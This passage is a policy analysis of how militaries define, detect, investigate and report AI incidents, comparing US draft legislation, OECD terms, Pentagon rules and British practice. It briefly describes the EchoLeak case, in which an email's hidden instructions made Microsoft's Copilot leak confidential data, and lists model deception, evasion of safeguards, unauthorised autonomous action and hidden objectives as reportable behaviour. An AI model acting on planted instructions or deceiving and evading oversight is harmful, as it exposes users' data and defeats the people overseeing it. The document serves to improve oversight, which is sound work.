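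Written limits can still be too vague to apply. Directive 3000.09 lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear under the directive whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If they did, analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to file a report.

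Good documentation also depends on testing. The Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association notes. With fewer trials, officials will know less about where a system stops performing well and so will be able to document less.

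### Warnings without harm

The House draft's near-miss clause covers behaviour that could have caused "significant" unintended harm under "reasonably foreseeable circumstances". The draft sets no minimum for actual harm. The OECD puts potential harm in a separate category, the "AI hazard", an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Under either wording, someone has to judge what might have happened in different circumstances, and people can disagree about how different those circumstances should be. For example, a mislabelled truck that caused no harm because the operator was alert could have been fatal if the operator had been tired.

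Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, objects that the phrase "could plausibly" gives a company's staff no clear procedure for deciding what to report. Suppose they learn that somebody will use their AI system to amplify an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If no expert on cyberattacks or water systems is on call, they might not know whether the attack could plausibly threaten national security.

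Ortega still wants harmless events to count if they are precursors, meaning events that remove a protection or could begin a dangerous sequence. American regulators of nuclear power, aviation and genetic research already require reports of such events. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator notified its regulator that a plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign that a meltdown was coming.

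To make precursors easier to recognise, Ortega proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a powerful model. The case would consist of claims about why the model is safe, with evidence for each, and an incident would be any event that weakens a claim. For example, a company might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-specialist attack critical infrastructure. If the company then found someone using the model for coaching on how to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report the incident.

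The proposal concerns publicly released models and extreme dangers, but the method could also work for military equipment. A programme office might claim that a classifier mislabels no more than three vessels in a hundred, or that a boat stops when it loses its satellite link. These claims would serve the same purpose as the limits of an envelope.

However, this arrangement gives companies a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega accepts this, and suggests that a government body could review each case and insist on general claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would deal with omissions but bring back some of the vagueness that the specific claims were supposed to remove. Ortega leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Military approvals have a similar weakness, because very little that a language model does will fall outside an approval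 for "lawful operational use".

The House draft has another category for weaknesses that nobody has triggered yet. A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could, among other things, create a safety risk or result in unintended behaviour. S. 4656 doesn't separate vulnerabilities from incidents. Its seven kinds of "covered incident" are:

- theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by the model itself
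- attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain or influence sensitive information or systems related to AI
- a compromise of the supply chain behind a model
- tampering with training data, instructions, safety filters or monitoring
- the discovery of a material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls
- "materially concerning model behavior" that the Pentagon had not previously heard about
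- any other incident for which the defence secretary decides that timely notice is necessary

None of these requires harm, and most concern the model's security. The main entry about what a model does covers concerning behaviour, including deception, evasion of safeguards, greater ability to carry out cyberattacks, and unauthorised autonomous action. This entry excludes behaviour that the Pentagon already knows about, so a supplier that discloses more at the start has less to report later. That is mostly a good incentive, although a blanket warning that a model "may behave deceptively" might exempt too much behaviour from reporting.

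### Five events compared

The table applies each definition to five invented events. For Ortega's test, it assumes that somebody has written a suitable case for the system.

| Event | House draft | S. 4656 | OECD | Directive 3000.09 | Ortega |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier labels a civilian truck as a missile launcher and an operator catches it | Incident, if a strike was a real possibility | Probably not | Hazard | No | Only if it weakens a claim about accuracy |
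| A drone boat leaves its area without damage | Incident, if the area was an approved limit | Possibly, as unauthorised action | Hazard, if harm was plausible | No | Yes, if the case claimed it would stay inside |
| A language model invents an intelligence source | Depends on how people used it | Probably not, if the Pentagon knew of the tendency | Hazard, or incident if listed harm followed | No, unless force followed | Yes, if it weakens a claim about reliability |
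| A jammed drone hits the wrong object | Incident | Unclear | Incident, if it hurt people or damaged property | Unintended engagement | Yes, if the case claimed resistance to jamming |
| A developer finds deceptive behaviour in its own tests | Probably a vulnerability | Incident, if material and undisclosed | Possibly a hazard | No | Yes, if the model is already in public use |

If the operator dismissed the truck's label at a glance, the event was probably an ordinary error. If a crew was already preparing to fire, the House draft's near-miss clause would apply. The guardrails clause probably would not apply, because one wrong label can fall within the approved error rate. Under Ortega's test, the event could even support the case if the case included the claim that operators catch wrong labels.

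Under the OECD's terms, how the drone boat case is classified depends on where the boat went. A collision is plausible in a busy shipping lane but barely plausible in empty ocean. The fault may be the same in both places, so an analyst who used only the OECD's terms would undercount it.

The invented source is the least predictable case. Developers commonly warn that language models make things up, so the Pentagon arguably knows about the behaviour already, and an invention isn't necessarily a deception. Under the House draft, the event is at most a near miss if an analyst checked the source and deleted it, but the harm clause could apply if a commander moved troops because of it. If the invention led to an air strike, the same question would arise under Directive 3000.09 as in the Minab case, because the commander meant to hit the building that was struck.

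A contractor could argue that the enemy's jammer, rather than the AI system, caused the harm in the jammed drone case. The directive largely avoids this dispute because its term depends on what the force hit and its definition of failure includes jamming. S. 4656 covers tampering with a model's data and software but does not mention radio interference, so the event might count only if the secretary decided it should.

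S. 4656 covers deceptive behaviour in a developer's tests more directly than any other event. The House draft would probably treat it as a vulnerability, but Section 1501 concerns AI systems "within the Department of Defense", so a company testing a general commercial model before offering it to the Pentagon might have nothing to report. Ortega's scheme begins with public release, and a problem the company found earlier would belong in the case itself.

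None of the five events clearly counts under every definition. Some of the differences are easy to reconcile. If an American unit filed the truck as an incident and an ally filed it as a hazard, an analyst could match the two records. The boat in empty ocean is a bigger problem, because an ally that used the OECD's definitions might keep no record of it.

### How broad the definition should be

The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the House definitions "incredibly broad". It noted that the draft does not define "harms" or make clear who must report. It also warned that contractors may become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government. Wiley's summary omits the word "significant" from the draft's near-miss clause, which makes the draft look somewhat broader than it is, but the objection is still serious.

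A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how many reports there could be. Suppose 50 patrol boats each label 200 vessels a day and get 3% wrong, for a total of 300 wrong labels a day. In one in a hundred of these cases, the crew starts preparing to fire before anyone notices the mistake. One in a thousand of those cases ends with a shot at the wrong vessel.

| What crews must report | Reports a year |
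|---|---|
| Every wrong label | 109,500 |
| Wrong labels after which the crew prepared to fire | 1,095 |
| Wrong labels that led to a shot | About 1 |

An office could not properly investigate 300 reports a day, and if it tried, it would probably overlook the three that mattered. But if crews reported only harm, the office would hear about the problem roughly once a year, possibly after people had died. A near-miss rule would bring in three reports a day from the whole fleet, which the office could read in full and which would still give it enough cases to compare. The exact ratios are guesses, but any system with frequent small errors and rare disasters will follow a broadly similar pattern.

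The objection that there would be too many reports is therefore strong against requiring a separate report for every error, but much weaker against reporting near misses. A rule that counted only events that caused harm would also exclude cases like the German warship's near miss in the Red Sea.

The House wording could allow for this difference if officials interpreted it sensibly. Software could count routine wrong labels, and a unit would report them under the performance clause only when the rate rose enough to be a material loss of reliability. A single wrong label would need its own report only if it came close to a serious decision. The draft doesn't say any of this, so the official in charge would have to explain what "materially" and "significant" mean.

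Named examples would help. Ortega points out that aviation and nuclear rules list specific events, such as a fire in flight or the activation of a reactor's protection system. A military list might include a boat leaving its area, a crew preparing to fire on a misidentified vessel, and an invented source reaching a commander. The general clauses would still be needed because no list can anticipate every new kind of failure.

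Wiley's point about contractors is harder to answer. The House draft covers vulnerabilities that arise during development and testing, when any model has plenty of faults, and it sets no minimum size for a "safety risk". A company that had to report every one of these faults would have good reason to delay showing its model to the government. Congress could make the reporting duty begin later, for instance when the Pentagon begins realistic trials. But a developer that found deceptive behaviour before then would have no duty to report it, even if an allied force was already using the same model.

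## How unexpected behaviour is detected and explained

Under any of these definitions, a report begins when someone notices a system doing something odd. People miss many such events. When they notice one, they can explain it only if someone saved the right records, and the records of an AI system are easy to lose.

### Noticing a deviation

Operators can catch some errors directly, without statistical analysis. If the classifier labels a vessel as a missile boat and a lookout sees fishing nets on it, the lookout can tell that the label is wrong. But if the classifier fails to mark a real missile boat, the crew has no label to check and may not notice the error.

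Automatic monitoring compares a system's performance in service with its test results. Suppose a classifier got 3% of its labels wrong in trials, and a crew checks 100 of its labels at sea. If the error rate had not changed, an alarm set to sound at eight or more wrong labels would give a false alarm about 1% of the time. The alarm would sound 79% of the time if the true error rate had risen to 10%, but only 13% of the time if it had risen to 5%. A crew that can confirm ten vessels a day would need ten days to collect 100 checks, and in that time a classifier that labels 200 vessels a day would produce 2,000 labels.

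Research cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that correct answers to check a deployed system against are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The paper collected the views of federal agencies and about 200 outside experts for NIST, the US standards agency. Some participants also didn't know what they were supposed to do after an alarm.

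Engineers can partly get around this by monitoring the inputs for data drift, a statistical difference between the images collected at sea and the test images. Hazier air or more small wooden boats could cause it. Software can detect drift and raise an alarm without knowing whether any label was wrong. The alarm shows only that conditions have become less familiar, and a decoy that resembles an ordinary ship may not trigger it.

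The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to support drift detection, automated alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The manual does not apply to generative AI, including language models, because the department considers its test procedures for such systems immature.

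A second sensor can reveal an error that the first does not show. If the classifier reports a missile boat while the vessel is moving at trawling speed and broadcasting a fishing boat's identity, at least one of these sources is wrong. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence that they are right, because separate faults can point to the same wrong answer. In 2003, two unrelated problems both made the British Tornado look hostile to the Patriot crew.

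Reviewers find other errors afterwards, from damage photographs or complaints by civilians. They concentrate on bad outcomes, but a good outcome can also hide a fault. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in a guidebook for developmental testing that outcomes alone are not enough and that testers must find out whether an AI system's decisions "were made for valid reasons". For example, a classifier that recognises warships by the harbour behind them would do well in port but badly at sea. Engineers have to build instruments into the decision-making software to discover this kind of fault.

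### Automation bias

People can miss even a visible error because they tend to accept a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this habit can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes. Their case studies include Army and Navy air defence.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured the habit in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or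 change their answer. Some recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong. The results below come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
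| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for detection because it leaves out the trials in which the AI was right. On that measure, wrong advice misled the cadets about one time in twelve. The public did little better than guessing in the practice trials, but the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Training may explain this advantage, but the experiment could not establish that.

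The last row probably overstates mistrust of AI. The paper describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if all the easier rounds with AI advice were counted, and about twice the number in which a contradiction was likely. If the count included rounds in which the AI agreed, cadets who kept a correct answer in those rounds would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

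Real operators may well miss more than the cadets did. The cadets had to answer before seeing the recommendation, whereas a crew often sees the software's label first. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. An approved military system would usually come with that description.

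Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A crew using a more accurate classifier may therefore have fewer mistakes to catch but be less likely to catch each one.

People also reject correct output from machines. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, under extreme stress, dismissed what the paper describes as a correct identification by the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. An operator's decision to overrule a machine is therefore weak evidence of a fault. It is more informative if the record shows what the operator believed before seeing the machine's output.

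### The evidence to preserve

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the system received, what it did and what people did in response. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the evidence needed to investigate incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and databases. Investigating a military vehicle or targeting tool requires most of the same records, plus some about sensors, crews and radio links.

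| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and the software around it | Whether an update introduced the fault, and who else is exposed |
| Settings, including standing instructions to the model | Whether investigators can recreate the conditions |
| Inputs, including raw sensor data | Whether the model received an accurate picture |
| Outputs, confidence scores and any written reasoning | At which step the error appeared |
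| The operator's screen and actions, with times | What people saw and how long they had to check it |
| State of the communications links | Whether a message or stop order arrived late or not at all |
| Tools and databases in use, and any errors they returned | Whether the fault began outside the model |

The times in different logs must come from clocks that agree. If a ship's log records a stop order at 10:02:05 and a drone boat's log records a turn at 10:02:04, investigators could not tell which came first if the clocks differed by three seconds.

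The first report should contain only some of this information. Ezell and colleagues would include the model version, the non-sensitive settings, a description of the tools and a redacted log. Developers and the organisations that deploy their models would keep the complete logs and a history of changes to the system, and give them to investigators on request.

This works only if the logs still exist when someone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. Those were commercial terms, and a military network can set its own. But officials were still reviewing the Minab school strike more than six months afterwards, so a 30-day limit would be far too short for a serious investigation.

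### From evidence to cause

Saved records let investigators replay an event and change one thing at a time. If a classifier labelled a fishing boat as a missile boat, they might proceed as follows:

1. Run the saved image through the same version of the model. If the label is now correct, suspect the integration, meaning the software that passes images in and labels out. It may have attached another vessel's label to the fishing boat.
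2. If the label is still wrong, try a clear picture of the same boat. A correct label would point to the environment or the camera.
3. If the clear picture also fails, look at the training data. A lack of similar boats would suggest a data problem. If there were plenty, the model may have learned the wrong features from them.
4. Check the operator's screen and actions. The software may have shown a low confidence score that nobody read, or left it off the display.
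5. Look for enemy action at every stage. A decoy can resemble an unfamiliar environment, and tampered training data can look like careless collection.

More than one of these causes may apply.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three overlapping groups. System factors are part of the agent's design, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, including unclear orders, broken tools and malicious text. The third group, "cognitive errors", covers the points where the agent's performance broke down. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

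Suppose an agent plans a supply route across a closed bridge. If the closure notice was in its input but had no effect on the output, the agent made an observation error. If it applied the notice to a different bridge, it made an error of understanding. If it recorded the closure correctly but chose the bridge anyway, it made a decision-making error. Sending a sound plan to the wrong unit would be an execution error. Classifying errors this way helps analysts find similar events, but they still have to explain why each error happened.

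The framework fits military use imperfectly because it has no obvious place for an officer who approves a bad recommendation. Ezell and colleagues borrowed from an aviation scheme that also covers poor supervision and organisational pressure. A military version would have to add those parts back.

Public databases rarely contain enough evidence for this kind of analysis. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles and lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database could list both as collisions with similar injuries and omit the difference in cause, which an engineer needs to know.

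Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has fixed this vulnerability, known as EchoLeak. From the public advisories, outsiders can tell that the filters failed and that the email supplied the malicious text, but not whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, or distinguished them and complied anyway. This matters to any headquarters whose assistant reads incoming mail, because the cause affects which defence is likely to work.

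A model's written reasoning can help explain unexpected behaviour, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Access to training data can also help. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to find a hidden objective in a model, and the team without access to the training data failed. Even a developer with full access may identify only a probable cause. After an OpenAI update made a model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

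The same categories apply to a targeting process such as the one behind the Minab strike. The New York Times reported that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. That is a data problem, while the bypassed warnings would be an operator or organisational problem. A language model within Maven could also have contributed without choosing the target. Records of when the site was added to the target list, what Maven displayed and who dismissed each warning would help separate these possibilities. AI's role depends on whether the officers would have approved the same strike without Maven's output.

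### Missing and changing evidence

A language model can give different answers to the same request, because software usually picks each word partly at random. Investigators can reduce the variation by restoring the original settings, including the "seed" that starts the random choices, although differences in hardware may still alter the result. If a model invents an order in one of every 50 attempts, 20 repetitions have only a 33% chance of reproducing the error, and about 150 are needed for a 95% chance. A few repetitions without the error are therefore weak evidence that the model is free of it, and investigators should report how often the behaviour occurs.

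Updates can also make a fault harder to explain. A programme office that learns of a dangerous fault will want to replace the software at once, and the supplier may withdraw the old version. Investigators who test the new version may then find nothing wrong. Before installing the repair, the office should keep a working copy of the old model, with its surrounding software and settings. The Department of Defense manual's versioning requirement would help, but it does not cover language models, which may change especially often.

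A model's developers, who know it best, may be unable to see what it did on a classified network. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that, in the same filing, the company said it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But if these claims are accurate, the developer can help to explain an event only if the government shares its logs, which depends on contracts and security clearances.

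Combat can destroy the evidence. When a drone boat sinks, its stored images are usually lost with it. Airliners carry protected recorders for this reason, but an enemy who recovered a military recorder could study the system's weaknesses. The boat could instead transmit a short record of each decision, unless jamming or orders to keep radio silence prevented it. Losses also distort the statistics. A fault that sends boats into rocks leaves fewer usable records than one that makes them stop, so a shared pool of reports could make the less dangerous fault look more common.

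### Recommendations for systems in service

The most relevant international recommendations come from American, Indian, European and Chinese experts who met unofficially for nearly two years. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the 22 practices they recommended. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) gives a fuller account.

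The experts want testing to continue until a system is retired, with new tests before each move to a different operating environment. Test plans should set out how officials will judge whether a deployed system still meets its goals, and provide for corrective action if it does not. They should also cover how to handle unanticipated errors and what tactical units may do when fielded models need updating. Systems that keep learning in service need special care because they can enter untested states. The patrol boat would need new trials before it left northern waters for the tropics, and a named person would need the authority to withdraw the classifier if its error rate rose.

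The practices also call for collecting and managing data during operations, but they don't specify which records to save, how long to keep them, or what error rate should trigger action. That is understandable in a text meant to suit systems from office software to missiles, but a programme office would have to supply the numbers itself.

The experts suggest that governments and international agencies consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" in exercises or operations. Such standards could define which events require an investigation, who may see classified information about the system, what repairs should follow and how much to disclose. They could also specify whether an investigation should ever extend beyond one country's jurisdiction, a question the experts left open. The practices they suggest do not bind any government.

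## How a report moves through a military

After a crew notices unexpected behaviour and saves the records, someone has to decide where to send them. The American military has no channel designed for AI, but it has three older ones, for accidents, cyberattacks and faulty equipment. In June 2026 the law firm Wiley noted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents.

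### Existing American channels

The accident channel deals with mishaps, the military's term for unplanned events that cause injury, death or damage. Pentagon Instruction 6055.07 sorts mishaps into classes by severity, and the worst ones get the largest investigations.

| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
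| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | At least one day off work |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | A lesser injury that still has to go on record |

These amounts took effect in October 2019. The Pentagon raises them from time to time, so the current figures may be higher. The rule about destroyed aircraft doesn't cover drones under about 1,320 pounds, for which only the cost matters.

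Sorting by cost works badly for cheap machines that share software. Suppose a fault makes a $2,000 drone fly into the ground. A unit would have to lose 13 of them in one event to reach Class D, and 1,250 to reach Class A. If 13 units each lost one drone in different weeks, none of the losses would reach the lowest threshold, even if 10,000 other drones had the same fault.

The services have ways to record smaller events. The Air Force has a "Class E" category for events below the thresholds that seem important for prevention, and the Navy has hazard reports. An AI near miss could be recorded as either, but this depends largely on someone in the unit deciding the event is worth the paperwork. Each service also keeps its own records.

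Damage from direct enemy action does not count as a mishap, so a drone that hits the wrong object because of jamming might never enter the accident reporting system. After a friendly fire incident, the regional commander orders a legal investigation, but a safety investigation is optional.

The second channel is for cyber incidents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on handling them has numbered categories for incidents such as intrusions, malicious software and denial of service. Category 9, "explained anomaly", is for suspicious events that turn out not to be malicious, including malfunctions and false alarms. If a planning tool starts inventing orders and the cyber team finds no intruder, the team can correctly close the case as an explained anomaly even though nobody has explained why the tool invented the orders.

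Reports of faulty equipment go through the third channel, the product quality deficiency report. Category I is for defects that could kill or seriously injure someone, destroy a weapon system or badly reduce readiness, and Category II is for the rest. A Category I defect does not need to have caused any damage, so this is probably the best existing channel for an AI near miss. But the form suits a product that fails to meet its specification or do its job. If a classifier is approved to get 3% of its labels wrong and stays within that limit, then even when it labels a fishing boat as a missile boat, it is arguably doing its job.

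Suppose a crew prepares to fire on that fishing boat, but a lookout stops them in time. The safety officer finds no damage, the cyber team finds no attacker and the maintenance officer finds no defect. All three could be right, and the event could still be missing from any central record. If the crew had fired, three offices could hold separate reports with no common reference number to connect them.

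### Safety investigations and legal investigations

A serious mishap in the American military normally leads to two investigations. The safety investigation tries to find the cause quickly to prevent a repeat. The legal investigation gathers evidence for discipline and compensation claims, and produces an account that families and the public can read. In the Air Force, a safety investigation board conducts the first and an accident investigation board conducts the second.

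The military separates safety investigations from disciplinary ones because people have good reason to stay silent if their answers could end their careers. An operator who approved a label without checking it might admit this to an investigator who only wants to prevent the next accident, but not to one who is considering a court-martial. Safety investigators can therefore promise witnesses confidentiality.

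The legal protection behind that promise is called safety privilege. It covers witnesses' confidential statements and the investigators' own analysis, conclusions and recommendations. Commanders may not use this material for discipline or to decide who should pay for the damage. The privilege does not cover factual evidence such as wreckage, flight data and maintenance records, which go to both investigations. The operator can still be punished, because legal investigators can interview them again, after warning them of their rights, and may establish the same mistake from the logs.

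The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, was badly hurt while ejecting from an F-106B in 1973 and sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment. The companies requested the confidential statements of Hoover and the airman who had maintained Hoover's parachute under the Freedom of Information Act. The court ruled unanimously that the Air Force could withhold them.

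In an AI case, the model version, sensor data and logs would count as facts, while the operator's account of what they believed before they saw the machine's output could be privileged. That account matters because a log records which button someone pressed but not why. A contractor's engineers can also receive a promise of confidentiality, which might make the company more open about weaknesses in its model.

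Pentagon rules, however, reserve these promises for mishaps involving complex or specifically military equipment and operations, so a mishap with a Patriot battery would qualify but one with an office assistant on GenAI.mil probably would not. The promises are also made as part of a formal safety investigation, which a harmless event often won't get. The privilege also keeps the most useful analysis from outsiders, including bereaved families and other operators of the same software who are not on the distribution list.

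### The British system

Britain reorganised military safety after losing Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. It caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, minutes after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when escaped fuel reached a hot pipe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the disaster for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The design had contained the danger for decades, and the aircraft's safety case, a documented argument that it was safe, should have identified it. Ortega proposes a similar document for powerful AI models. BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod's safety case but left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not tell the Ministry of Defence how much was unfinished. Officials had also treated earlier fuel leaks and a burst hot-air duct on another Nimrod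 as isolated events.

The review blamed organisations and individuals by name, but also called for a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without fear but still answer for reckless ones. It recommended an independent regulator for military flying, and the Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010. In 2015 the ministry merged this regulator, the regulators for other military activities and a team of accident investigators into the Defence Safety Authority.

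The head of the authority is a senior officer outside the chain of command that runs operations, and can order a service inquiry after a death or serious accident. The inquiry establishes what happened and recommends changes without assigning blame, and the ministry usually publishes a redacted report. British aircrews report near misses on a standard form, the Defence Air Safety Occurrence Report. The authority is still part of the ministry, so it is not independent of the government. In the United States, each service normally investigates its own mishaps.

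This system has already dealt with automated aircraft. In October 2014 a Watchkeeper, a British Army drone that can land itself, crashed at an airfield in Wales. The published inquiry found that the drone's operators had overridden some of its protections so that it could land in bad weather. The finding covers both the operators and the software, as an investigation of an AI system would need to.

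The British regulators divide their work by type of activity, such as flying, ships, land vehicles and explosives. An AI fault in a drone would go to the aviation regulator. But a language model that drafts orders for all three services has no obvious regulator, and a fault that appears in both a drone and a ship might go to two different regulators.

### The procedure in the House draft

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give American AI events a channel of their own. Section 1501 of the May 2026 draft, whose broad definitions cover near misses and vulnerabilities as well as harm, sets out this procedure:

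1. The defence secretary must require "prompt reporting" of every covered incident and vulnerability to one designated official.
2. The official puts the reports into a standard form and decides whether each one needs a Department-wide, programme-level or local response.
3. In Department-wide and programme-level cases, the official coordinates whatever response seems appropriate, such as repairs, retesting or limits on where units may use the system.
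4. A Department-wide case also requires a written plan of corrective action, and someone must confirm that any fixes in the plan are in place before operational use continues.
5. The official looks for trends across all reports and issues guidance, alerts and recommendations.
6. Each year from 2027 to 2031, the secretary tells the congressional defence committees how many reports came in, how the official sorted them, what patterns appeared and what should change.

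For the crew that nearly fired on a fishing boat, the main improvement is at the first step: their safety, cyber and maintenance officers would no longer need to agree on what kind of event it was, because one office would receive the report regardless. The programme must also give analysts a way to get logs, system data and information about the model in good time, which none of the older channels guarantees for AI.

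Much then depends on the second step, because a first report from one boat will often look like a local matter, and the draft requires no particular response to local cases. To sort it correctly, the official would need to know which other units run the same model and in what conditions. The Patriot Project Office lacked that kind of knowledge before Dhahran. The draft would let the official reclassify a case when a second report arrives, but doesn't require it.

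The check in the fourth step is the strongest requirement, but it has two weaknesses. First, it confirms only that someone has carried out the fixes. Retesting is just one of the responses the official may choose, so a unit could install an update, have somebody confirm the installation and go back to sea with the same fault. Second, the requirement has no exception for combat. Read literally, it means a Department-wide label could take a targeting tool out of use mid-campaign until the fixes were in place. An official under pressure from commanders would then have a strong reason to label the problem programme-level instead.

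The draft sets no deadline for submitting a report, sorting it or warning other users. It also sets no start date for the programme, although the first annual report is due in 2027. At Dhahran, the Israeli data arrived in time, but the warning to users was slow and vague. A deadline for reports alone would not have solved that problem, and a limit on the time between a credible report and a usable warning would have been more useful.

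There is no independent investigator either. The secretary chooses the official, who could come from an office that buys AI systems or promotes their use. The official can analyse reports and coordinate repairs, but the draft does not specify who establishes the cause. The programme office and the contractor would probably do this, and both have an interest in the answer. After the Nimrod disaster, Britain decided that the people responsible for an aircraft should not make the final judgement on its safety.

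The draft does not mention allies. The programme must emphasise sharing lessons "as appropriate", which would allow the official to warn a foreign government but not oblige anyone to. Allies might eventually read the annual reports, which must be unclassified apart from an optional secret annex, but a yearly summary of trends would arrive too late to warn anyone about a bad update.

Finally, the draft does not explain how the new channel would work alongside a mishap investigation into the same event. If a misdirected drone injured someone, the operator might describe what happened to safety investigators under a promise of confidentiality and then give the same account in an AI incident report, which would be protected differently.

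### Protection for people who report

That protection comes from a "protected disclosure process" open to service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at every level. The Department may not retaliate against someone who uses it in good faith, or take adverse action over their job or contract, "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley warned that this wording might protect contractors less than they would hope.

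The word "alone" may leave room to punish people who report. Suppose the operator in the fishing boat case reports that they approved the label without checking it. Their commander could not punish them just for filing the report, but might punish them for skipping the check, even if nobody would have known about it without the report. Or the commander might cite both the report and two late arrivals in a poor evaluation, and argue that the report was not the sole basis.

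A company would face a similar risk. If a contractor reported that its classifier failed in haze, the programme office could cancel the contract for poor performance and use the report as evidence. Congress probably could not rule this out completely, because the military has to be able to stop buying a product that does not work. Individuals have a better case for stronger protection than companies do, because an operator is often the only person who can give an honest account of a mistake, whereas the government can require a company to hand over test results as a condition of its contract.

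The wording has another gap, which Wiley did not discuss. It restrains only the Department, so it would not stop a contractor from dismissing an engineer for filing a report. Existing law protects contractors' employees who disclose certain wrongdoing or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but an engineer might struggle to show that an odd pattern of labels met that test.

The draft also leaves unclear whether the protection covers compulsory reports. One subsection requires reports to the designated official, and another creates the protected process, through which people "may" report. The ban on retaliation and the procedures for guarding company secrets both refer to the protected process. The secretary could settle this by sending every report through that process, but the draft doesn't require this.

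Safety privilege keeps a statement out of disciplinary proceedings, but a commander can still punish the same mistake on other evidence. Section 1501 forbids punishment for making a report but does not prevent its contents from being used as evidence. An operator deciding whether to admit a mistake would probably worry more about the contents being used than about being punished for reporting. Congress could bar the use of a good-faith report against its author, except in cases of deliberate misconduct or lying. American civil aviation already gives limited immunity to pilots who report.

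### The programme in Congress

In June the full House Armed Services Committee broadened the programme. The committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a package of amendments, includes three that concerned the programme. Representative Sara Jacobs wanted it to capture failures in the interaction between people and AI, including "inappropriate reliance on AI outputs". Representative Ro Khanna added worrying behaviour related to control of AI, and Representative George Whitesides added details of deaths and injuries to the annual reports.

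The programme became Section 1502 of the bill that the House Armed Services Committee reported on June 15. Its list of incidents now included a system that fails to respond when an operator tells it to disengage, and one whose operation "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy". The final wording weakened Jacobs's point, because it mentions risks from "human-machine teaming" in the programme's purposes but not in the definition of an incident. An officer's excessive trust in a tool would therefore count only if the event also met one of the tests in that definition.

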